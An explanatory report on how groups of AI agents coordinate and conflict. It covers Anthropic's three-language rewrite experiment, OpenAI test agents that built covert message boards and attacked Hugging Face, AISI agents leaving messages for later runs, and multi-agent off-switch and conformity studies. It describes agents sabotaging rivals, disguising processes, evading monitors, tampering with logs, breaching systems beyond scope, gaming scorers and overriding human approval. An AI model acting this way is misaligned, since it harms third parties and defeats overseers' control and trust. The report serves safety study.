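Unlike the experiments so far, one Anthropic test had no solution that would satisfy every agent. Anthropic ran it after seeing a similar problem in real use. It told three copies of the same model to rewrite a program on a shared machine, but gave each a different target language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

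Each agent found that its work kept disappearing. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own versions and sabotaged the others, at first by stopping rival programs and later with software that stopped them automatically and kept itself running. Some agents disguised their programs as something harmless or as another agent's work, and others disabled their rivals' accounts.

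Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups. In a settlement by force, one agent shut the others out of the machine. In a settlement by passivity, all but one gave up. In a truce, all three agreed on a way to stop. The remaining episodes never settled. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either were settled by force or never settled, while 98% of the Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce.

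The agents could make truces once they realised that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Many then removed their sabotage, left written apologies and asked for a human to decide. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," referring to a background program it had disguised.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a tournament to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers let the winner take over. In one episode, the Rust agent had looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. This kind of truce is better than sabotage, but it isn't obviously what the users wanted. Two of the three agents abandoned their instructions because of a contest that no user had approved. Asking a person to decide seems safer, and the agents could have done that at the start.

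### Why agents fight when a deal would be better

Fighting takes time and can damage the thing in dispute, so some agreement would usually leave every side better off. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states go to war anyway. Two of his answers, private information and the inability to commit, have become standard explanations of wasteful conflict, and they don't depend on the parties being states.

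Suppose agents A and B both want control of a project worth 100. A would win a fight 60% of the time, and each would lose 15 by fighting. A can expect 60 − 15 = 45 from a fight, and B can expect 40 − 15 = 25. Any split of the project's value that gives A between 45 and 75 is better for both than fighting.

Private information can rule out such a deal. If A thinks it would win 80% of the time, it will demand at least 65. If B thinks it would win 60% of the time, it will demand at least 45. These demands add up to 110, more than the 100 there is to divide. The two could compare what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

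Two agents who know everything, including that peace would be better for both, can still fight if neither can commit to keeping the peace. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100, each loses 15 by fighting, and whichever attacks first wins 90% of the time. Attacking first is then worth 90 − 15 = 75. An agreement would have to give each agent at least 75 to remove the temptation to attack, but that would take 150, and there is only 100 to divide.

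In the migration experiment, the agents most needed to know each other's motives. Each agent knew its own instructions but had to guess why the others were interfering. This problem is easier than the one in the example because the agents had little to gain by hiding their instructions. A plain message could resolve the confusion, and apparently did in many of the truces.

The commitment problem was harder to remove. An agent with full control of the machine could lock out the others at any moment, so each agent had an incentive to strike first. This may help explain why Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often locked their rivals out, then restored access and made peace. A locked-out rival can't break a truce while the two sides negotiate it. Mythos Preview's reasoning in one episode fits this account. It weighed the chance that cutting off the others might harm real colleagues against an endless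 fight that would make the system unusable.

Anthropic's simpler explanation is that models that are better at carrying out plans can use force sooner, and that this skill doesn't make them more cooperative. Both explanations could be true. To test whether the fear of a first strike matters, researchers could rerun the experiment with no agent able to lock out the others. If it does matter, the agents should make peace sooner.

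Taking away that power is also a practical remedy, because agents can more easily trust a truce that none of them can break quickly. Programs that can read each other's code can make a promise binding in another way, which a later section explains.

### Would better planning solve the problem?

A planning agent has to predict what others will do and then act on the prediction. *Position* (2024), a paper on how to test language models, calls the first ability literal theory of mind and the second functional theory of mind. Having one doesn't guarantee the other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model predicts that its opponent will play rock and then plays scissors, which loses.

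*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measured how much this gap hurt three models' play. The researchers read each model's beliefs about hidden facts, such as the opponent's strategy, from its internal activity, then calculated the best move given those beliefs. That move would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games, so the models had most of the information they needed but didn't use it.

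Results for other models are less clear. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) separately asked language models to state their beliefs and to choose a move in simplified poker and similar games. The moves were only 5% to 24% of the way from random play to full consistency with the stated beliefs. But only the question about beliefs assumed an opponent who played perfectly, which may account for some of the mismatch.

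In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), GPT-5.4 chose the best action 66.7% of the time when it had to work out the situation for itself, and 96.3% of the time when the researchers gave it the correct belief just before it decided. These results come from one model and 54 decisions in each condition, but they suggest that a capable model can act on a belief it is given at the right moment.

The coding results fit this fairly well. The CooperBench agents with wrong expectations had usually been told their partner's plan but didn't use it when they wrote their own code. Among agents that could exchange messages, adding the partner's task to each agent's instructions raised Opus 4.8's success on contradictory tasks from 20% to 56%, most of the way to what one agent achieved alone. Software could do something similar by showing an agent any new messages before each edit, which would probably help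 sooner than waiting for a model that checks for them unprompted.

More capable models don't reliably coordinate better. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents could coordinate through a shared store of notes, though nobody told them to. OpenAI's cheapest model coordinated in 45 of 49 trials, while a model from Google's more expensive Pro range never did. The difference came mainly from whether agents wrote anything in the store, and partly from whether they checked it again after their partner had written.

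Better prediction could make conflict worse, because an agent that foresees a lockout has a reason to attack first. Hammond and colleagues expected greater capability to reduce miscoordination but not necessarily conflict. The Mythos 5 truces are limited evidence that it reduces conflict too, because much of that fight came from a misunderstanding, which better reasoning should solve, and giving way only meant leaving a task unfinished. A harder test would involve two agents that each knew exactly what the other wanted, and whose users would lose money if the agents backed down.

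## Isolated test agents that organised an attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing built their own message board, although OpenAI had tried to isolate them and, unlike the coding agents in the previous section, they had no messaging tool. About 1,200 agents used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was large-scale collusion, because the agents cooperated where OpenAI wanted each to work alone.

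Most of the public evidence comes from two accounts published on 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's technical report on the whole episode. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), looks closely at what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which included each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

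### Notes in a shared software store

OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, a package store on its internal network. Agents in separate sandboxes used the same store, and many used the same login.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file and saved a note to the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began to find such notes and write their own. The login that OpenAI had given them for fetching packages also let them write files, so they didn't have to break into anything.

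Stigmergy is biologists' term for coordination through traces left in a shared environment. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) summarises the theory, which began with studies of termites. A trace can be part of the work itself, as when a half-built column prompts a termite to add to it, or a separate signal, such as a scent trail. OpenAI's agents left both kinds. Some wrote to shared systems only to store notes for themselves or test what a system could do. Others found these files, inferred that other agents were present, and began writing messages.

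Agents need very little encouragement to use such traces. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a store that the instructions described as part of the agent's own workspace. Two of the agents each had the data for half of a calculation and needed the other's result. When all four shared one store, both agents in the pair got the right answer in 49 of 50 trials, and in 47 of 50 when another researcher rebuilt the experiment. No pair succeeded when each agent had a private store.

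Whether agents read each other's entries depended on an ordinary instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting". Agents running GPT-6 Astra read another agent's entry in all 50 trials with the instruction, but in only 1 of 50 without it, because they then looked only at the start, when the store was empty. This falls short of deliberate communication, since an agent that reads a number it needs may not realise that another agent wrote it. The agents at OpenAI went further and addressed one another.

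### A clean-up that lasted a day

OpenAI had several chances to notice the first board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using it. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test whose agents had turned Artifactory into a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents crashed the store. Staff found that agents had been misusing it, took it offline, removed the shared login from new runs and brought up an empty replacement. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not know about the board or understand why it mattered.

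Tests resumed on 7 July. By the next afternoon, agents were writing to one another again, this time by creating folders whose names were the messages.

The clean-up probably failed because it removed the notes but not what the model had learned from them. OpenAI reports that the model behind most of the later activity was trained while the first board existed. Anderson suggests that, more generally, each clean-up favours the groups best able to survive it. One recovery is weak evidence for this, and the model's training history adequately explains that recovery.

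### One agent asks for help

The main board began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets that let them run for days.

After many hours, one of them concluded that its flaw could not give it the flag. It had noticed that other agents were using the same store and that it could create folders there. Late on 8 July it created a folder and used the name to ask for ideas. This started a message board, though the agent didn't know that a smaller one had already been running for several hours in another part of the store. Another agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the new board.

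Within hours, the group had found a way to produce the right flag for any task without solving it. The agents could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and they believed that a scorer would also read their transcripts and fail anyone who had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI used no such scorer, but most of what the group did next, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to understand or fool it. Since nearly all the agents ran the same model and relied on the same paper, few were likely to question this belief.

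Over the next few days, agents broke into systems at OpenAI, Hugging Face and elsewhere, tampered with records of their own actions, and evaded automated security checks.

### Who gave the orders

About ten hours after the main board opened, a new agent arrived, which Wijk and colleagues call PHASEONE[big]. It had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and PHASEONE[big] took over much of the planning. It reasoned that it should delegate and "not own everything", and it worried that too many agents were duplicating one another's work.

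The newcomer sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed part of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

This agent had a lot of influence even though it could neither pay nor punish anyone, but it did not control the board. Most assignments came from other agents, and when the attack on Hugging Face took off, different coordinators emerged and divided the work into "lanes". Much of the group's progress needed no orders. By an automated count, agents posted about 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas and 19,000 that asked questions or made requests, but fewer than 4,000 that dealt explicitly with coordination.

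Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But the pairs in CooperBench did worse than single agents. The type of work may explain the difference, since a search for tricks is easy to divide among agents, as was the search for security flaws in Anthropic's experiment.

### Rules for shared tools

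The agents made up rules for shared files and tools. An owner looked after a file, a HOLD was a request for everyone else to leave it alone, and a VETO blocked another agent's plan. In one team, only one agent was supposed to write to a particular file. The file disappeared and its owner stopped answering. A teammate had a copy, but wondered whether breaking the rule would be worse than having no file. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown so that others could object, and restored the file when nobody did. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate and promised not to overwrite the file.

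These rules often failed. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when none arrived. Another found that somebody had changed its shared code despite a HOLD. It suspected a reckless or malicious agent and rushed to undo the change. The agents in Anthropic's three-language experiment had jumped to a similar conclusion when their work kept disappearing.

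Conventions spread when agents copied one another, without a central plan. An agent created the first personal mailbox on 9 July, but no other agent ever posted in it. About five hours later, a second agent that was struggling with the length of the main list created one too, apparently independently. Other agents used the second mailbox, and more mailboxes appeared over the following hours.

Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July an agent accidentally posted as another and set off an action it hadn't intended. Agents then introduced digital signatures. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check their signatures, and agents sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. Signatures prove that two messages came from the same author, which is the kind of checkable evidence the CooperBench pairs lacked. They work only if readers check them, and at least one agent acted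 on a signed message without checking its signature.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could easily end an agent's run. One agent volunteered to test a way of restarting its environment, said it would report back, and sent no further messages. Within ten minutes, other agents were posting warnings on the board not to repeat the test.

Other experiments could help only agents that were still running. Each agent was scored after it had submitted its answer and stopped running, so it could not use anything it learned about the scoring process. Several agents still arranged for information to reach the board after their own runs ended. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to take part.

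Economic theory would predict that few agents volunteer for experiments that lower their own chance of passing. Suppose an experiment reduces an agent's chance from 5% to zero but raises the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. On average, the group gains three passes and loses 0.05. A selfish agent would still refuse, because it bears the whole loss and gets none of the gain. It would free-ride instead, using what others discover without contributing. Wijk and colleagues saw little free-riding and describe agents that wrote of helping their "peers" or the "collective".

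Many of these volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing a flag they hadn't earned. One called its prospects "maybe already near zero". Agents were less willing when the risk was greater. The agent that first proposed sending back information about the scorer cancelled its attempt shortly before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too great. Another promised to take part in a dangerous experiment, then tried to delay by two hours. A recruiter replied that the agent had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others, and the agent seems to have gone ahead.

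But some agents also gave up large remaining budgets or spent time on problems unrelated to their own tasks. They may have learned to do this in training, or they may have had reasons to care whether their copies succeeded. A later section discusses the second possibility.

### Why almost everyone joined the attack

Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents active on the board were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face. Then an agent reported a breakthrough and another confirmed it. Over 90% of the 533 agents active during this period soon joined in. The investigators used AI to label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their chains of thought when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

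| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution to the task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

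Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they hoped to get something useful for their own task, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help, but expected to find something interesting and share it.

The agents knew they were doing something they shouldn't. Their instructions told them to use only the intended flaw, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One acknowledged this but continued, giving its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it." Very few held back. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and obeyed when a fellow agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). The agents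 could therefore enforce a limit when one of them proposed it, but they rarely proposed any.

A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them did. Some thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to report anything and didn't look for one. A few instead posted their concerns on the message board, where they reached the agents carrying out the attack.

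The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so those that found it may have been easier to persuade. The 90% figure therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten agents of this kind would join an attack.

### What drove the agents to look for each other

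The clearest cause is that many agents had tasks they couldn't do. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved. The notes in May also began with a task that needed a missing file.

Nobody knows exactly how many of the tasks are impossible. The test's makers estimate that the intended flaw cannot work for 30–40% of the target programs, but models have found correct answers to 78% of the tasks. Either the estimate is too high or models got some of those answers in ways the makers didn't intend.

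OpenAI also found that participation could rise with reasoning effort, the amount of reasoning it allowed an agent. A longer run gives an agent more time to come across the board and to run out of legitimate ideas. OpenAI had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers can buy, to measure the most its models could do.

The third cause is training. OpenAI teaches its leading models to divide work among several agents through an official collaboration tool. It believes the habit generalised, so agents looked for collaborators even without the tool. In rare cases, agents in training used improvised channels to swap answers, and training then reinforced this. Over one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

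Later experiments support parts of this explanation. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of five identical agents on working out hidden mathematical functions. The prompt mentioned a message board but not other agents, and each agent's score depended only on its own answers. Among OpenAI's models, the weakest posted nothing and the strongest, GPT-6 Astra, posted about 35 messages per run. In a further test of five models, the ones that learned from one another posted more when their tasks overlapped more, and least when they had the most chances to collect their own data. Agents have the most reason to ask for help when they are stuck on a task they share with others, as many were in ExploitGym.

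Eichhorn and colleagues also found that Google's Argon 4 posted about 29 messages per run and gained the most from the board, its average score rising from 0.63 to 0.94. This behaviour therefore does not arise only from OpenAI's training methods. Greater capability does not automatically produce it either, since three of the four Claude models in the study never posted.

Instructing agents not to communicate may not stop them. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the first step of the incident by adding one line to a configuration file, listing a shared message board. Although the prompt included an instruction not to message other workers, 39 of the 50 agents that lacked a key posted on the board.

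### Mythos 5 and the messages for later agents

On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, detected unusual traffic leaving one of its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took harmful actions aimed at real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

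One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. Ending a run therefore didn't undo its effects, because agents in the next run could still use what the agent had left online.

This case involved fewer agents than OpenAI's and far less organisation, but the two had much in common. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and in several runs a mistake in the prompt had made the agent believe it couldn't solve the task as intended. But agents in other runs misbehaved even though they had everything they needed, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the behaviour. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood their actions were real. Some may have thought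 the people they were dealing with were part of the test.

### Limits of the evidence

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual cyber safeguards. OpenAI removed some details of the research model's training from the investigators' account, and the investigators could not run the model themselves. OpenAI's own report also leaves out the exact prompt (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

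The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not read millions of words of transcripts by hand, so AI agents did most of the analysis. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues say the agents made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever test agent they were reading about, and may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. The investigators found no sign that the model lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

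The basic counts are more reliable. The investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly sampled messages to agents in their set of transcripts, although for a few the link was only likely. The agents' motives are less certain, and the transcripts don't cover agents that never found the board. OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which excluded the activity in May and the question of whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

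### Outlier or warning?

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew agents away from their goals. It also says its products have protections that the test lacked. In early experiments, running models with the software and instructions that OpenAI's customers use cut their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold.

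In the same report, OpenAI tells other organisations to expect attacks by groups of agents and calls the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape". This is consistent with the agents' behaviour being an outlier, since criminals could deliberately organise what OpenAI's agents organised by themselves. But it means that the ability is not an outlier and will persist.

Anderson thinks the behaviour may recur too. These agents misbehaved in particular circumstances, and hundreds of them did so together because they shared a model. Safety work often concentrates instead on a model that secretly pursues one bad goal everywhere. Anderson also expects AI companies to train more agents to work in groups, which would strengthen one of the causes OpenAI itself identifies.

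The scale of the incident may well have been exceptional, because few organisations run tens of thousands of persistent agents at once with the safeguards off. The behaviours that contributed to it are more common. Agents built a board in May during ordinary training, rebuilt it a day after OpenAI's tests resumed, and left messages for one another in AISI's tests of a different company's model. *LLM WikiLeaks* (2026) describes another board that agents set up on a public German-language wiki. However, AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

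OpenAI's factor of 100 is less reassuring for large groups of agents than for single agents, because one agent is enough to start a board. If each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting one, about 20 will. If each becomes a hundred times less likely to do so, there is still an 18% chance that at least one will. This calculation ignores that the other agents would presumably also be less willing to join. It also assumes that safeguards deter agents from starting boards as much as from breaking into systems, but OpenAI measured only the effect on breaking into systems.

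### What OpenAI has changed

On 19 July, an internal alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the test. The next day, about a week after the attack ended, it found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI also shut down 311 parts of the store that agents had used for messages, and later removed the store from the test environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

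OpenAI has since restricted network access for research agents and put high-risk ones in stronger sandboxes. It is also isolating or replacing the services that agents share. This matters more than removing one store, because the agents had found several ways to leave messages in Artifactory and other ways to leave them elsewhere. Any service that two agents can both write to may become a channel, so OpenAI would have to separate or watch every such service.

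OpenAI is also extending automated monitoring of chains of thought to training and testing. Unauthorised coordination between agents will be one of the triggers for its incident response, and staff who receive a serious alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and seldom thought about hiding it from people, but a group that did try to hide would be harder to catch.

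New training will teach models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside official channels, as Kovacs reported in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If this works, agents would have trouble recruiting others through a new message board. The training will have to be selective, since OpenAI still wants its agents to accept work from one another through the collaboration tool.

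AISI is making similar changes to its network controls and monitoring, and will also check that each task can be solved in the intended way. This check is probably the easiest precaution, and it is useful because many of OpenAI's agents went looking for help because they were stuck. Testers could also give agents an official way to report that a task is impossible or that other agents are misbehaving. OpenAI's plan does not include one, although some of its agents noticed the attack, thought about telling someone, and saw no way to do it.

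## Groups of agents that behave worse than their members

Most safety tests cover one agent at a time. A developer checks that a model refuses harmful requests and stops when told to, but a customer may then run fifty copies of it together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents that are safe individually may still be unsafe as a group. The attack on Hugging Face is inconclusive evidence for this because the agents that joined it were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so a better test would start with agents that behave well alone.

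### Two agents that would each accept shutdown

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and lets people shut it down. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three co-authors used a simple model, the off-switch game, to explain why an agent might do this willingly. The agent has a plan that may help or harm a person. It can carry out the plan at once, wait for the person to approve or reject it, or switch itself off. The agent wants what the person wants. The person knows the plan's value, but the agent can only guess it. If the person never makes mistakes, waiting is at least as good as acting, because the person will block the plan only if it would do harm.

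Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, study a person who does make mistakes. This person approves the plan with probability e^(*u*/*β*) / (1 + e^(*u*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means more mistakes. When *β* is 1, the person approves a plan worth 1 about 73% of the time, and a plan worth −1 about 27% of the time. If the agent's guess about *u* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the agent is willing to wait as long as:

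|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² / (2*β*)

So an agent defers when it is unsure of its own estimate or when the person is reliable.

Suppose agents A and B each control one advertising campaign for the same firm, and both want the firm to profit. Each expects that, running alone, its own campaign would earn 0.48 and the other's would lose 0.48. With *σ* and *β* both at 1, the limit is 0.5, so each agent would wait for the manager's approval if the other campaign were off. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the firm earns 0.4 times the value of A's campaign plus 0.6 times the value of B's. The first number in each cell is the profit A expects, and the second is the profit B expects.

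| | B launches | B waits | B switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **A waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **A switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If B switches off, A prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48). But if B launches or waits, A does better by launching. B's best reply to a launch is to launch too, so the only equilibrium is for both agents to launch, overriding the manager. Each would expect more profit if both waited, much as in the prisoner's dilemma. Here, though, the agents share a goal and disagree only about which campaign will work.

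The shared budget causes the trouble. Once B's campaign is running, A's campaign takes 40% of B's money, so A's choice changes the profit by 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values. A's expected gain is 0.38, down from 0.48 when B was off. But the variance also falls, from 1 to 0.32, which lowers the limit for waiting from 0.5 to 0.16. The expected gain is now above the limit, so A launches to avoid the risk that the manager will mistakenly run B's campaign alone.

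Agrawal and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the values of the agents' actions add up, however many agents there are. B's choice then adds the same amount to each of A's options, so it can't change which option is best. Small departures from additivity can break this guarantee. If running both campaigns earned a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expected 0.40 from its own campaign would instead expect 0.55 and stop waiting. A designer could reduce the risk by giving each agent a separate budget.

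The proof shows that groups can fail this way, but not how often real ones do. The margin in the example is small, 0.49 for waiting against 0.48 for launching, and the manager is rather unreliable. If the manager never made mistakes, the problem would disappear, because waiting would simply let the manager choose the best option. The two agents also can't talk, and neither reconsiders its view despite knowing that the other disagrees about both campaigns. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that communication might help agents agree to wait, although agents that can talk might also mislead each other.

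### The same job for one agent and for an organisation

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Anthropic, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to organisations of agents running the same model. Ten of the tasks asked for a business proposal for a client. The researchers based each of these on a case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company, so every client's problem had a profitable solution that a regulator considered illegal. In one, a regional bank wanted to expand and raise its profit margins. According to the case against Countrywide Financial, that company had done this through discriminatory lending.

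In the organisations, agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern emailed one another, and one of them wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing. A language model then graded each proposal for business value and for ethics, defined as how well it followed the published principles that Anthropic trains Claude on.

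With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations' proposals were better for business but less ethical than those from single agents. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from gave the single agents an average ethics score of 0.72 out of 1 and the organisations 0.38. Single agents also refused more often, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical, but leaving out refusals narrowed the gap by only about a fifth, from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale.

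Shen and colleagues found two likely causes in the transcripts. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, did it without considering whether the whole plan was ethical, whereas an agent working alone saw the whole plan. When agents with broader roles objected, the others ignored them and then stopped emailing them, so the final author heard mostly from agents that had no objections.

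Reviewers didn't stop groups from behaving worse than their members. One of the two software tasks was to recommend news articles from a collection in which fake news attracted more views. In one run, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself, but approved the proposal without comment. Shen and colleagues suspect that a reviewer can make things worse because each agent assumes another is responsible for ethics.

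Part of the gap may arise because organisations are better at pursuing a badly chosen goal. In the other software task, agents had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The organisations tried more approaches and found cheaper policies, which missed more cases of sepsis. Any system that got better at cutting costs would tend to do the same. But greater skill doesn't explain why organisations dropped the agents that objected.

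The gap also depends on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the difference in ethics scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) nearly disappeared in two of the three settings:

| Setting | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Training a model to behave better alone can therefore carry over to groups, but it doesn't do so reliably. OpenAI's models behaved about as well in groups as alone, but this isn't very reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini's organisations struggled to send emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues also tried 90 organisations with 3 to 16 agents and different reporting lines, and found that the layout had only small effects.

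Attackers can use the same division of labour on purpose. Anderson describes a hacking group, known as GTG-1002, that had Claude split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and then gave those tasks to other Claude agents. An agent that sees only its own task has no apparent reason to refuse it, and a monitor that checks agents one at a time can likewise miss the campaign.

### When to believe the odd one out

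The consultancy agents ignored colleagues who objected, but groups can also overlook useful facts that nobody has a reason to hide. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the first candidate's three strengths. The second candidate has four equally important strengths, but each agent knows only one of them, and no two agents know the same one. Every agent therefore prefers the first candidate, although together they know enough to choose the second.

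Anthropic tested groups of four agents on decisions like this about hiring, investment and property, with 400 trials for each model. After discussion, groups running Mythos 5 voted for the better option about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so 17–36% of the time. Most models therefore did worse in groups than the 50% expected from guessing, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Anthropic compares this to studies finding that people in groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and either don't mention facts that only they have or don't press them once a consensus has formed.

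Majority pressure makes this harder to correct. Huang and colleagues found that repeated discussion could lead a group to adopt the majority's view even when its moderator initially opposed it. Agents also abandoned plans that met the required standards when an apparent authority preferred something else.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured this pressure with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They repeatedly picked one agent from a group, told it what all the others supported, and asked for its own choice. For almost all models and opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion fits one formula:

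*P* = ½ [1 + tanh(*k*(*m* + *h*))]

*m* is the share of the group supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, *k* is how strongly the agent follows the majority, and *h* is its own leaning. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. With *k* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group picks the first opinion 60% of the time, but only 6% of the time if 90% of the group supports the second. A group that starts with such a majority keeps it, even though every member leans slightly towards the first opinion.

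De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment, a strong term for a group settling on an opinion it wouldn't have reached from an even start. They also write that small numbers of hostile agents can tip a group permanently. In their main example, 35 agents that never changed their minds tipped a group of 50, and the group didn't switch back after they left. The lasting change is worrying, but 35 is not small relative to 50. In another case, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect, because the model's own preference for renewable energy over fossil fuels was too strong.

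Anthropic's other experiment shows why training agents to give more weight to a lone voice, as these results might suggest, could backfire. A listener had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

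No single level of suspicion fixes both failures. An agent that distrusts whatever only one source says will do well against the lying scout, but it will also dismiss the colleague who knows the second candidate's hidden strength. A more trusting agent is more likely to believe them both.

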